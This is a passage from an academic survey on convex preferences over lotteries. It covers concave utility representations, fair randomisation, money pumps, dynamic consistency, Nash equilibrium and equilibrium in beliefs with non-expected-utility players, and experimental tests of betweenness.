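Let t < t′ be two levels of weighted utility between 0.4 and 0.9. For lotteries with no chance of x₂, weighted utility equals p₃, the probability of x₃, so raising it from t to t′ requires increasing p₃ by t′ − t. For lotteries with a 50% chance of x₂, weighted utility is (0.287 + p₃)/0.85, so increasing p₃ by 0.85(t′ − t) is enough. Both increases raise F by the same amount, Δ.

1. The plane for t′ lies above the graph at the lower level. Applied to lotteries with no chance of x₂, this gives Δ ≥ s(t′)(t′ − t).
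2. The plane for t lies above the graph at the higher level. Applied to lotteries with a 50% chance of x₂, this gives Δ ≤ 0.85 s(t)(t′ − t).

So s(t′) is at most 0.85 s(t), however close the two levels are. We can go from 0.4 to 0.9 in any number of steps n, so s(0.9) is at most 0.85ⁿ s(0.4) for every n. Hence s(0.9) cannot be positive. But it must be positive, because moving more probability from x₁ to x₃ is still an improvement at that level. F therefore cannot exist.

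### Betweenness and concavity together give expected utility

The same reasoning applies to any flat indifference sets that are not parallel, even if they do not fan out from one point. Take two such lines in the triangle and divide the levels between them into n steps, each of width A/n at one place. At another place, the step widths differ from A/n by amounts that add up to at least some fixed D, which is nD/A relative to a step of width A/n. Each step makes s fall by at least the corresponding proportion, so s at the lower line is at least 1 + nD/A times s at the upper one. No finite slope can satisfy this for every n unless D is zero, which means that the lines are parallel.

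Fenchel gave an earlier example of this kind. The function y + √(x + y²) has the value m along the line x = m² − 2my, so its level sets are straight and their slopes differ. Monteiro proved a general result for preferences over bundles of goods in which more is better, and explained how to extend it to other convex domains. The proof uses a lemma of Fenchel's. Applied to lotteries, the lemma concerns the lowest expected value of a fixed function v among lotteries that the representation assigns a value of at least t. If the representation is concave, this lowest expected value is a convex function of t, because mixing the lotteries that attain it at two levels gives a lottery whose value under the representation is at least the average of the two levels.

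*A simple proof of the nonconcavifiability of functions…* (Reny, 2013) develops an intuitive argument by Robert Aumann into a theorem for convex subsets of any real vector space. The theorem requires continuity only along line segments. Indifference sets count as parallel if, for any two of them, the flat spaces they span either do not meet or one contains the other.

For preferences that satisfy betweenness and monotonicity, a concave representation therefore exists only if the preference is expected utility. The flat indifference sets must be parallel, so one utility function describes them all. Gul's disappointment-averse agents have convex preferences that satisfy Negative Certainty Independence, but in the example with $0, $3,000 and $4,000, the slope of their indifference lines varies between 3 and 6, so no change of scale makes the representation concave. Cautious expected utility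 describes this agent by converting each expected utility into a certainty equivalent and taking the lowest. No change of scale can reduce all those conversions to adding a constant.

An economist who assumes both betweenness and a concave V has therefore assumed expected utility, perhaps without noticing. The problem does not arise on finite sets, where Kannai (2005), in *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets*, constructs concave utilities for convex preferences. If mixing with something strictly better always helps, one can work down the ranking and place each level far enough below the one above it. For weighted utility, the required gaps grow without bound as more lotteries are added. Kannai (1992), in *Non-standard concave utility functions*, showed that every reasonable convex preference has a concave utility if its values may lie in a suitable extension of the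 real numbers. Such an extension includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, so a slope can shrink by 15% more than any finite number of times and remain positive.

### Which results need a concave function

Most results about convex preferences use only the shape of the upper contour sets, so they do not depend on the scale of V. For example, a mixture is at least as good as its worst component, and the best lotteries in a convex menu form a convex set. The same is true of Cerreia-Vioglio's formula, whose proof separates a lottery from the convex set of better ones, and of Dekel's result on diversification, which compares a mixture with the worst of the assets.

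Results that use the size of differences in value require a concave function. One example is the undistorted infimum of expected utilities. Another is the test that uses a single neutral mixture to determine whether an agent maximises expected utility, because it relies on a concave function touching a straight line. Hosoya adds that concavity lets economists use Lagrange multipliers to derive a consumer's demand, and that Gérard Debreu's "least concave" utility exists only if some concave utility does. Every other concave representation is a concave transformation of the least concave one. For an expected utility preference, the least concave representation is expected utility itself.

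*Concave utility question* ends by doubting that any simple axiom on rankings will guarantee a concave utility function. Maccheroni's condition on mixtures with the best outcome does guarantee one for convex preferences, but the square root of the product rule shows that the condition is stronger than necessary. Hosoya, following Franz Alt's work from 1936, instead assumes that the agent can compare the sizes of improvements as well as rank lotteries. For example, the agent can judge whether moving from p to q is a bigger improvement than moving from q to r. The utility function that measures these sizes is concave exactly when, for any p and q, moving from p to ½p + ½q is at least as big an improvement as moving from ½p + ½q to q.

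Hosoya wants this information for welfare analysis, where the scale can decide the answer. Suppose two people both have the preferences of the running example, and a planner adds up their utilities. If V measures their utility, giving c to one and w to the other is as good as giving each an even chance of c and w, since both allocations total 1. V³ ranks lotteries in the same way as V, but if it measures their utility, the unequal allocation still totals 1 while the equal one totals only 0.25.

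## Can a rational agent strictly prefer a mixture?

The agent in the running example would rather have a coin flip between a and b than either one for sure. An agent who is unsure what the outcomes are worth can use the coin as a hedge, and someone who must choose between two people can use it to be fair. Critics reply that the agent's reason for flipping the coin remains after it lands, so the agent will want to flip again and will pay to do so.

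### Fair chances

Peter Diamond gave the best-known example in 1967. As *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes it, a planner has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B, and is indifferent about who gets it. Independence requires the planner to also be indifferent between giving the good to A and flipping a coin, but many people would prefer the coin because it gives both citizens a chance. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) retells Machina's version, in which a mother has one treat for either Abigail or Benjamin.

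Epstein and Segal built a theory of social choice on this intuition. They assume that each person maximises expected utility, that the planner's ranking is continuous, and that the planner prefers p to q whenever someone likes p better and nobody likes it less. Two more axioms apply when the planner is indifferent between p and q. First, swapping the weights in a mixture of p and q makes no difference to the planner. Second, if one person strictly prefers p while another strictly prefers q, the planner strictly prefers ½p + ½q to both. These assumptions hold exactly when the planner ranks lotteries by a function of people's expected utilities that is quadratic, increasing and strictly quasi-concave.

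A planner who ranks lotteries by the product of two children's expected utilities can strictly prefer flipping a coin for a treat to giving it to either child outright. If the treat is worth 1 to the child who gets it and the other child's utility is 0, giving it to either child scores 0, while the coin flip scores ½ × ½ = ¼. The planner's preference over lotteries is convex.

Epstein and Segal also mention that lotteries limit corruption and prejudice. They cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots. But an expected utility maximiser could also value a lottery because it prevents prejudice. Only the idea that a chance is worth something to the person who loses requires a strict preference for the mixture itself.

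John Harsanyi, who had derived a weighted sum of utilities from independence, rejected that idea. In *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, Segal reports the objection that a lottery does not make the final allocation more equal, since one person still gets everything. Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the accidents of birth, which already distribute talents at random. Epstein and Segal answer that the planner has a reason to randomise only between options that tie, and that earlier accidents may have broken the tie. Their theory leaves open how far back the planner should look for such accidents.

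### Paying to flip again

Suppose the agent in the running example holds a, which scores 0.2, and can swap it for a coin flip between a and b. The flip scores 0.5, so the agent swaps. Once the coin lands, the agent has either a or b, each of which scores 0.2. If the agent ranks lotteries as before, another flip scores 0.5 again, so the agent flips again and never settles on either outcome. Benjamin could likewise ask for another flip if the coin gave the treat to Abigail. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, observe that caring about fair procedures can lead to the same inconsistencies over time as violating expected utility.

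The agent will also flip at some risk of w, the worst outcome. Suppose each flip carries a 10% chance of w. A flip then scores 0.45, which still beats 0.2. After ten flips, the agent has only a 35% chance of having avoided w, and even then it holds a or b, neither of which is better than the a it started with. Judged at the outset as a single lottery, the ten flips score 0.17, so the agent itself ranks them below keeping a.

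An outsider who knows the agent's preferences can exploit them in two steps:

1. The agent holds a 49% chance of c. The outsider offers the coin flip between a and b in exchange. It scores 0.5, so the agent accepts.
2. Once the coin has landed, the outsider offers a 21% chance of c in exchange for whichever outcome the agent got. That outcome scores 0.2, so the agent accepts again.

The agent strictly preferred each swap, yet has gone from a 49% chance of c to a 21% chance.

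### What Green proved

Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, worked out which preferences have this weakness. The agents in the paper have preferences over money lotteries that are continuous and respect first-order stochastic dominance. An outsider can replace an agent's wealth with a lottery that resolves in stages, and after each stage can offer a new lottery in place of the remaining one.

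Suppose the agent starts with a sure amount of money. Green proved that if the agent is mixture averse, no series of acceptable swaps leads to a stochastically dominated result. If the agent is not mixture averse, meaning that it strictly prefers at least one mixture to both of its components, the outsider can lead it from some sure amount to a certain loss.

The risk-seeking rank-dependent agent with w(G) = √G and u(x) = x illustrates the loss. It values $4 for sure and a 16/81 chance of $9 at $4 each, but their even mixture at $4.67, so it swaps $4.66 for the mixture. If the coin flip yields the chance of $9, the outsider buys it for $4. The agent ends up with $4 either way, a loss of 66 cents. The same offers, with every amount cut by a seventh, then take the agent from $4 to about $3.43.

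When a mixture-averse agent accepts a staged lottery in place of a sum of money, at least one branch is at least as good as the lottery, and so at least as good as the money. The same holds at every later stage, so at least one path ends in an outcome at least as good as the original sum. The agent therefore cannot lose money in every case.

So among convex preferences, only those that satisfy betweenness pass Green's test. But Green's result relies on three assumptions about the agent. First, after chance has resolved, the agent ranks whatever lottery remains by the same V as before, as if the earlier stages had never happened. Second, the agent accepts every swap that looks at least as good at the time, without considering what the outsider might offer next. Third, before the coin lands, the agent cares only about the final probabilities, not the stages that lead to them.

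### The mirror problem for mixture-averse agents

Mixture-averse agents are safe only if they start with a sure amount. The pessimistic agent with w(G) = G² and u(x) = x values both $4 for sure and a 2/3 chance of $9 at $4, but values an even mixture of the two at $3.33. Suppose the agent already holds this mixture, so a coin flip will give them $4 on heads and the gamble on tails.

Before the flip, the outsider offers to replace the gamble with $4 for a fee of 60 cents. The agent accepts, because $3.40 for sure beats $3.33. If the coin lands tails, the outsider offers the gamble back in exchange for the $4. The agent now values the two equally, so the outsider adds a cent to secure the swap. However the coin and the gamble turn out, the agent ends up at least 59 cents worse off than if they had made no trades.

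Green proved that the outsider can do this to anyone who violates independence, provided the outsider can observe how the agent's original risk turns out. This includes agents who satisfy betweenness but do not maximise expected utility. Green regards the case against them as weaker because it depends on the agent starting with a particular risky position. That is a poor defence, since most people's wealth is risky. Anyone who uses Green's first result to argue that a taste for mixtures is irrational has to explain why the second does not show the same about every other departure from expected utility.

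Mixture aversion also conflicts with breaking ties at random. Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, starts from the intuition that someone who is indifferent between two options is permitted to flip a coin to decide. The pessimistic agent should not flip, because the flip is worth 67 cents less to that agent than either option.

### Dynamic choice and betweenness

An agent can be inconsistent over time even without the outsider that a money pump requires. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, studied agents who face a sequence of choices and chance events. An agent is consistent if they choose whichever plan gives the best final lottery, and consequentialist if their choice at each point depends only on what can still happen.

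Peter Hammond showed that consistent, consequentialist agents satisfy independence. Suppose, as in the usual defence of independence, that a coin gives r on tails, but that the agent chooses between p and q after it lands heads. A consequentialist who prefers p to q will choose p on heads. Since the agent is consistent, the plan to choose p must be the best one, so the mixture of p with r is at least as good as the mixture of q with r.

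Machina had objected that a person who has just missed out on r might be disappointed and so might reasonably choose differently. Gul and Lantto therefore proposed a weaker condition, which they call weak consequentialism. If p was among the best lotteries available at the outset, and the agent later reaches a point where p is still available and every other option was also available at the outset, then p must still be among the best choices. The agent has no reason to be disappointed, because p is still available, and no reason to be elated, because there are no new options.

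The running example violates even this condition. Let m be the coin flip between a and b, and suppose the agent can either take a or enter a draw. The draw gives b on tails and a choice between a and m on heads. The best plan is to enter and take a on heads, which amounts to m and scores 0.5. But m is also available after heads, so weak consequentialism requires that choosing it there be just as good. Choosing m after heads gives a 25% chance of a and a 75% chance of b, which scores only 0.35.

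The mixture-averse version of the example, which scores lotteries by the higher of the two expected utilities, fails too. Suppose the draw offers a choice between a and b on heads and gives b on tails. Taking a at the outset scores 0.8, and so does entering and taking b on heads. Weak consequentialism then requires that entering and taking a on heads be just as good, but that plan is the coin flip between a and b, which scores 0.5.

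Gul and Lantto proved that, for consistent agents whose preferences are continuous and respect stochastic dominance, weak consequentialism is equivalent to betweenness. Two other conditions are also equivalent to it:

- If two plans are both best, so is any plan that follows one of them in some events and the other in the rest. In the running example, "a on heads, b on tails" and "b on heads, a on tails" both score 0.5, but "a on both" scores 0.2.
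- In each decision problem, the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function, which may differ between problems. No such function can rank a coin flip above both of its components.

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, point out that requiring consistency over time has led different theorists to expected utility, betweenness, mixture aversion, or no restriction. The theorists' conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about choices after the uncertainty is resolved.

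### Letting past risks count

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) found no restriction. He held that an agent who violates independence should still take into account how a coin could have landed. In a phrase that Gul and Lantto quote, the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it still affects what the agent wants.

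Epstein and Segal state the rule formally. Suppose the agent would have received q with probability α, but the other branch has occurred. The agent then prefers r to s exactly when

αq + (1−α)r is better than αq + (1−α)s.

An agent who follows this rule never wants to abandon the original plan, because the comparison is the same one the agent made at the outset.

In the running example, suppose the coin lands heads and the agent gets a, whereas tails would have given b. The agent still evaluates keeping a as ½a + ½b, which scores 0.5. Flipping again would give ¼a + ¾b overall, which scores 0.35. Swapping a for a 21% chance of c would score 0.205. The agent rejects both, and would give up a only for at least an 80% chance of c.

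The same calculation applies to the mother. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if she tossed again after one child had won, that child would have only a one-quarter chance overall and the other would have three-quarters, so the second toss would undo the fairness of the first.

In an example from Epstein and Segal, a planner has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to divide between two people. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. The planner maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities, so the best plan is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose person 1 wins the health. If the planner applies the product rule afresh, the plan now scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving both units of money to person 2 scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the planner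 abandons the plan. Under the rule that takes the past into account, the planner maximises u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which gives the winner extra weight because the coin could have gone the other way. The plan then scores 172 and the alternative 156, so the planner keeps the plan.

Letting the past count seems natural here because the loser had a fair chance. It is harder to justify when the coin was a hedge. After heads, the agent in the running example ranks the remaining options by expected utility under u alone, and after tails, under v alone. If the agent flipped the coin because they did not know whether u or v was right, they now behave as if they were sure, even though the flip gave them no information about which was right.

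Wakker points out that the rule also makes today's choice depend on everything that might have happened in the past, although Machina suggests that remote possibilities can be ignored once their effect has faded. The choice even depends on what the agent would have chosen in situations that never arose. Suppose the agent can choose a, b or another flip whichever way the coin lands. After heads, the agent can take a and count it as half of a fair mixture merely because they would have taken b on tails. Wakker expects some readers to find such "vacuous promises" unsatisfactory, and replies that anyone who gives up consequentialism has to accept them.

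A preference for mixtures may also not survive a long history. Kim Border and Uzi Segal showed in 1994 that if the agent's preferences are smooth and the forgone part of the past is fixed, the ranking of what remains approaches expected utility as the original probability of reaching the present situation approaches zero, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. Wakker gives an example in which this convergence fails because the agent also had choices to make in the forgone branch.

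### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender can instead keep consequentialism and distinguish outcomes by how they came about, so that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". The mother prefers the outcomes that follow a toss, and once the coin has landed she has no reason to toss again. She can even maximise expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that people value chances for their own sake, and that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half of the good itself. They leave open whether to include these chances in the outcomes. Stefánsson (2015) develops a theory in which the value of what happened often depends on what could have happened.

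If the outcomes include their histories, however, the mother no longer strictly prefers a mixture. The toss mixes two other outcomes, which she likes better than the two she could have chosen directly. So the defence shows that tossing the coin is rational, but not that strictly preferring a mixture is. Any violation of independence also disappears if the theorist may distinguish outcomes freely, so a defender has to say which differences in history matter. Whether the good was allocated fairly is a plausible candidate, because other people have claims on it. Gul and Lantto similarly treat the mother as a special case that concerns equity and is less relevant to a theory of rational choice under risk.

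With the enlarged list of outcomes, the agent must also rank some impossible lotteries. Expected utility theory assumes a ranking of all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that gives "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" with certainty. A mother could not offer that lottery, because a fair toss might have given the treat to Benjamin.

### Sticking to the plan

According to a third defence, which leaves the outcomes unchanged, the agent should choose a plan at the outset and carry it out. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. The agent in the running example plans to accept the result of the coin flip and does so, even though another flip is available.

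It is hard to say why the agent should comply. If the agent's present ranking still puts a new flip at 0.5 and a at 0.2, keeping a means acting against that ranking for the sake of an earlier one. Robert Strotz argued in 1956, for choices over time without risk, that such a plan needs some means of commitment. Harsanyi likewise objected that nobody has to act on the result of the coin flip.

A sophisticated agent, who foresees their own later choices, can avoid losses without any commitment. If offered a trade of a 49% chance of c for the coin flip, this agent predicts that they will later accept a 21% chance of c in place of the flip, and so refuses. But the agent then also gives up the benefit of the flip, which was the reason for the preference.

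Bradley and Stefánsson argue that, where fairness is at stake, a sophisticated agent can still carry out a plan to randomize. Suppose a planner can give a good to R, or can toss a coin between B and G, with a small loss to whoever wins. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to R may seem better because it avoids the loss, and a planner who foresaw this would never toss. But if a chance has value in itself, B and G have both already benefited by the time the coin lands. Giving the good to R would destroy that benefit, so the planner has a reason at that point to honour the toss.

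They do not extend this defence to ambiguity, where the agent prefers known probabilities to unknown ones. In their example, the agent learns something after making a plan but before acting on it, and sticking to the plan would mean disregarding what it learned. They would rather give up reduction, the assumption that the agent treats a plan carried out in stages like a single lottery with the same results. In *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016) find that dynamic consistency makes an ambiguity-averse agent indifferent to randomising before the uncertainty resolves, though the agent may still strictly prefer some randomisation afterwards.

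Dropping reduction can also remove the agent's preference for mixtures. Dekel and colleagues describe an approach of Segal's in which the agent first replaces each branch of a staged lottery with something equally good, then evaluates the result. In the running example, a and b each become a 20% chance of c, so a coin flip between them is worth 0.2. The agent would never pay to flip again, but would not want to flip the first time either. The agent could still value ½a + ½b at 0.5 if it came as a single lottery, in which the agent doesn't learn the result of the flip before receiving the prize.

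## What does convexity do for equilibrium in games?

Many games have no equilibrium unless the players can randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others, meaning that no other strategy would give that player a better lottery. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if the players maximise expected utility. The proof also works if their preferences are only continuous and convex.

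### Why the proof needs convex sets

In a game between two players, Row and Column, each pair of mixed strategies has a set of best-reply pairs. Each pair in the set combines one of Row's best replies to Column's original strategy with one of Column's best replies to Row's. An equilibrium is a pair that belongs to its own set.

Kakutani's fixed point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) states the theorem for a compact convex set and a closed map that assigns a nonempty convex subset to each point. Here, closed means that if strategies converge and best replies to them converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the strategies. Nash's *Equilibrium points in n-person games* checks these conditions. Continuous preferences are enough to make the sets of best replies nonempty and the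 map closed, which leaves the condition that each set is convex.

Without convexity, a map that assigns a set to each number from 0 to 1 may have no fixed point. Suppose the map sends every number below ½ to 1, every number above ½ to 0, and ½ to both 0 and 1. The map has a closed graph and its sets are nonempty, but no number belongs to its own set. If the map sent ½ to the whole interval, which is convex, ½ would be a fixed point.

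Convex preferences leave no gaps between a player's best replies. With Column's strategy fixed, mixing two of Row's strategies gives the same mixture of their lotteries. If both strategies are best replies, convexity makes any mixture of them at least as good, so the mixture is a best reply too. Expected utility gives the same conclusion through linearity, but the proof that an equilibrium exists uses linearity for nothing else. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, points out that von Neumann's 1928 theorem on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, already assumed only quasi-concavity.

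### Being willing to mix and wanting to mix

Consider this game, where each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 4, 1 | 4, 0 |

There is no equilibrium in which both players choose an action for certain. If Row plays Top, Column wants Right, but then Row wants Bottom, so Column wants Left, and then Row wants Top again.

Column can only get 1 or 0, so they want the highest possible chance of 1, whatever their attitude to mixtures. Column wins with Left when Row plays Bottom and with Right when Row plays Top, so they are willing to mix only if Row mixes evenly. If Column does not mix, Row's best reply is a single action, and Column would then switch. So in any equilibrium Row must play Top with probability ½, and Column must play Left with a probability q that makes this even mixture a best reply for Row.

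Suppose first that Row maximises expected utility with u(x) = x. Top is worth 9q and Bottom is worth 4, so they tie when q = 4/9, and every mixture of the two is then also worth 4. In equilibrium, Row mixes evenly and Column plays Left with probability 4/9, though Row would be just as happy with any other strategy.

Now let Row have rank-dependent utility with w(G) = √G, a convex preference. If Row plays Top with probability p, the chance of getting at least 4 is 1 − p(1−q) and the chance of getting 9 is pq, so the strategy is worth

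4√(1 − p(1−q)) + 5√(pq).

When q is about 0.269, Row's unique best reply is the even mixture, which is worth 5.02, while Top is worth 4.67 and Bottom 4. Because Top and Bottom are not equally good, the usual way of finding a mixed equilibrium, looking for the probabilities that make a player's actions equally good, would give the wrong answer here.

Crawford recovers something like the usual method by replacing each player's preference with the expected utility tangent to it at the equilibrium. The equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of this tangent game. For Row, the tangent utilities of 0, 4 and 9 are 0, 2.51 and 9.32, so Top is worth 0.269 × 9.32 = 2.51, the same as Bottom. Conversely, if the original preferences are convex, an equilibrium of the tangent game is an equilibrium of the original.

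### A game with no equilibrium

If Row is instead the pessimist with w(G) = G², playing Top with probability p is worth

4(1 − p(1−q))² + 5(pq)².

This curve is U-shaped in p, so its highest point is at p = 0 or p = 1. Top ties with Bottom when 9q² = 4, which gives q = 2/3. This is the pessimist's earlier tie between a sure 4 and a 2/3 chance of 9, whose even mixture is worth only 3.33. At any other q, the better action beats both the other action and the even mixture. So Row never mixes evenly, and the game has no Nash equilibrium. Row's best reply jumps from Bottom to Top at q = 2/3, skipping the mixtures in between, like the map without a fixed point.

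In Crawford's example, a zero-sum game, Row wins an amount a if both players choose their first action, b if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. If a and b differ and at least one player is strictly averse to mixtures, the game has no equilibrium.

If a = b, however, the game has a mixed equilibrium even if both players dislike mixing. When each player mixes evenly, Row has an even chance of winning a, and neither player can change this by switching strategy. Crawford cites a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium of this kind only if each payoff appears equally often in every row and equally often in every column. Such games are very rare. More generally, Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010) find in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* that almost no games have a mixed equilibrium when players have what they call "convex risk valuations",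 a form of risk aversion, though equilibria in which nobody randomises can still exist.

A similar problem arises when each action yields several kinds of payoff and a player applies a utility function to their expected amounts. The agent in the running example does this by taking the minimum of two expected utilities. According to *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021), if the utility function is strictly quasi-convex, a player mixes only between actions with the same expected payoff of every kind, and an equilibrium may not exist.

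Liking some mixtures is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium either. In *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, Phade and Anantharam (2020) describe a game between two players, Row and Column, in which Row gives too much weight to small chances of the best outcomes and too little to large ones. Row's first action pays 4 or 0 and the second pays 3 or 1, depending on what Column does. As Column becomes more likely to choose the action that makes Row's second one attractive, Row's best reply jumps from never playing the second action to playing it 99.6% of the time. The jump skips the even mixture, and Column mixes only if Row mixes evenly, so the game has no Nash equilibrium even though Row sometimes strictly prefers a mixture.

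### Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs

Nash equilibrium requires Row to be as uncertain about Row's own action as Column is. Crawford argues that this is odd, because people usually know what they are about to do. In an equilibrium in beliefs, the probabilities describe what each player expects of the other. Column's belief about Row must be an average of Row's best replies, given Row's belief about Column, and the same must hold with the players exchanged. Each player knows the other's belief.

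Suppose Row believes that Column will play Left with probability 2/3, and Column believes that Row is equally likely to play Top or Bottom. The pessimistic Row then has two best replies, Top for sure and Bottom for sure, and Column's belief is an even average of them. Column is indifferent between Left and Right, so every probability of Left is a best reply, including 2/3. These beliefs are the game's only equilibrium in beliefs. Row plays Top or Bottom and does not have to randomize.

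Crawford proves that every finite game with continuous preferences has an equilibrium in beliefs by replacing each player's upper contour sets with their convex hulls. Players in this altered game have convex preferences, so it has a Nash equilibrium. That Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium in beliefs of the original game, because a best reply in the altered game is an average of best replies in the original one. If preferences are already convex, Nash equilibria and equilibria in beliefs coincide.

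The table gives the equilibrium for four versions of Row. The disappointment-averse version follows Gul's theory with β = 1 and satisfies betweenness.

| Row's preference | Equilibrium | Chance of Top | Chance of Left | Value of Top | Value of Bottom | Value of even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Nash | 1/2 | 4/9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Disappointment averse | Nash | 1/2 | 8/13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
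| w(G) = √G | Nash | 1/2 | 0.269 | 4.67 | 4 | 5.02 |
| w(G) = G² | In beliefs only | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

Under expected utility, Row's attitude to risk affects how often Column plays Left but not the chance of Top, because that chance has to keep Column indifferent. Crawford shows that the same is true when both players are averse to mixtures. If Column strictly likes mixtures, however, a change in Row's payoffs generally changes Row's probabilities too.

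Equilibrium in beliefs does not explain why Column should believe that Row is equally likely to play Top and Bottom. Row is indifferent between them, and as Crawford says, the model does not determine which one Row chooses. The same problem arises under expected utility. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave conditions on what players know about each other under which their beliefs form an equilibrium, and *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends the result to a large class of other preferences.

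Another possibility is that players learn from experience. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, study players who repeatedly choose the best single action against the frequencies of their opponent's past actions. They prove that in games with two actions each, these frequencies converge to an equilibrium if each player's advantage from one action over the other changes sign exactly once as the opponent's probabilities vary. Here the pessimist's advantage from playing Top is 9q² − 4, which changes sign only at q = 2/3, and Column's advantage from playing Left changes sign only when Top has probability ½. The frequencies therefore spiral towards the equilibrium in beliefs, although Row never randomizes. Liang and colleagues also construct a game in which a continuous-time version of this process fails to converge. In that game,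 one player has two actions and judges each by the average of its worst outcomes, while the other player has three actions.

When players like some mixtures, it matters whether they can use a randomising device. Phade and Anantharam call a strategy that a trusted party or machine carries out for the player a "black-box strategy". Their game with no Nash equilibrium has an equilibrium in beliefs where Column plays the second action with probability 0.34. Row either plays the first action for sure or uses a device that picks the second 99.6% of the time. Without the device, the equilibrium probability of Column's second action is about 0.38, which makes Row indifferent between Row's two actions.

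### When does the coin land?

All these calculations reduce the players' two sources of chance to a single lottery. Dekel and colleagues do not make this reduction and instead use Segal's method, which replaces each branch with its certainty equivalent. The order of the stages then matters, even though the players move simultaneously.

Suppose Column plays Left with probability 2/3 and the pessimistic Row tosses a fair coin to choose between Top and Bottom. If Row thinks of the coin as landing before Column moves, each side of the coin leads to something worth 4, so the mixture is worth 4. If Row thinks of Column as moving first, Row faces an even chance of 9 or 4 after Left, worth 5.25, and an even chance of 4 or 0 after Right, worth 1. A 2/3 chance of 5.25 and a 1/3 chance of 1 is worth 1 + (2/3)² × 4.25 = 2.89. If Row instead reduces the two stages to a single lottery over final payoffs,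 the same strategy is worth 3.33.

Dekel and colleagues prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if all players see themselves as moving first. For such a player, a mixture of actions with the same certainty equivalent is as good as each of those actions, while giving weight to a worse action makes the strategy worse. The player's best replies are therefore all the mixtures of their best actions, which form a convex set. In the game above, Row mixes evenly and Column plays Left with probability 2/3. These probabilities are the same as in the equilibrium in beliefs, but now Row is willing to toss the coin and abide by the result.

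If Row moves second, the game still has no equilibrium, because Row's value remains a U-shaped function of the probability of Top. Dekel and colleagues show that a player who moves second has a convex set of best replies in every game only if the player maximises expected utility. They leave open whether some weaker condition could guarantee an equilibrium without making these sets convex. An expected utility maximiser behaves the same way under either order. For any other player, the order changes the set of equilibria in some games, and the rules of a simultaneous game do not determine which order is right.

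Timing is also a problem for players who like mixtures. If the coin selects Bottom, the Row player with w(G) = √G would rather switch to Top. The equilibrium therefore requires Row to commit to the result, as Crawford assumes players can. Row would also stick with Bottom under Machina's rule, by which forgone risks still affect a player's preferences. Dekel and colleagues object that this rule conflicts with backward induction, the standard method of solving a game from its last moves, because a player's later preferences then depend on branches the players never reached.

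Suppose instead that Row ranks the actions afresh after the coin lands, and considers only strategies that Row would carry out. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proposed a restriction of this kind. Row can then mix only when Top and Bottom tie, which happens when Left has probability 16/81. Row's best mixture then plays Top with probability 9/26, or about 35%, but Column mixes only if Row plays Top with probability ½. So the game has no equilibrium under this restriction, even though Row's preference is convex. Dekel and colleagues explain that the map to best replies may no longer be closed, and that guaranteeing an equilibrium with this approach leads back to betweenness. The disappointment-averse Row satisfies betweenness. When Left has probability 8/13, this Row is indifferent among Top, Bottom and every mixture, so has no reason to refuse the coin or ignore its result.

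## Do people choose mixtures because they prefer them?

In many experiments, people take a mixture of two lotteries when they could have had either one outright, or choose differently when the same question comes up again. A strict preference for mixtures would explain both. But people also choose inconsistently because they make mistakes, and some may not know which lottery they prefer. The newest experiments test these explanations against each other, and the results favour mistakes as the explanation, though less strongly than the main figures suggest.

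### Early tests of betweenness

The oldest tests rely on single choices. Let m be a mixture of p and q. Someone who chooses p over q and m over p ranks the mixture above both of its components, while someone who chooses p over q and q over m ranks it below both. Either pattern violates betweenness.

In experiments by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) and Sopher and Narramore (2000), people chose among two lotteries and a mixture of them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) report in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* that people in both experiments tended strongly to choose the mixture.

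Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho (1994) reviewed earlier tests of betweenness, ran their own, and found violations in both directions. Rank-dependent agents would violate betweenness in both directions if their w were concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones. Violations were less systematic when Camerer and Ho described the mixture in two stages, with a first draw deciding which lottery to play. People who value each branch separately, as in Segal's approach, would have no reason to violate betweenness in that case. The difference suggests that people do not always reduce a staged lottery to its final probabilities.

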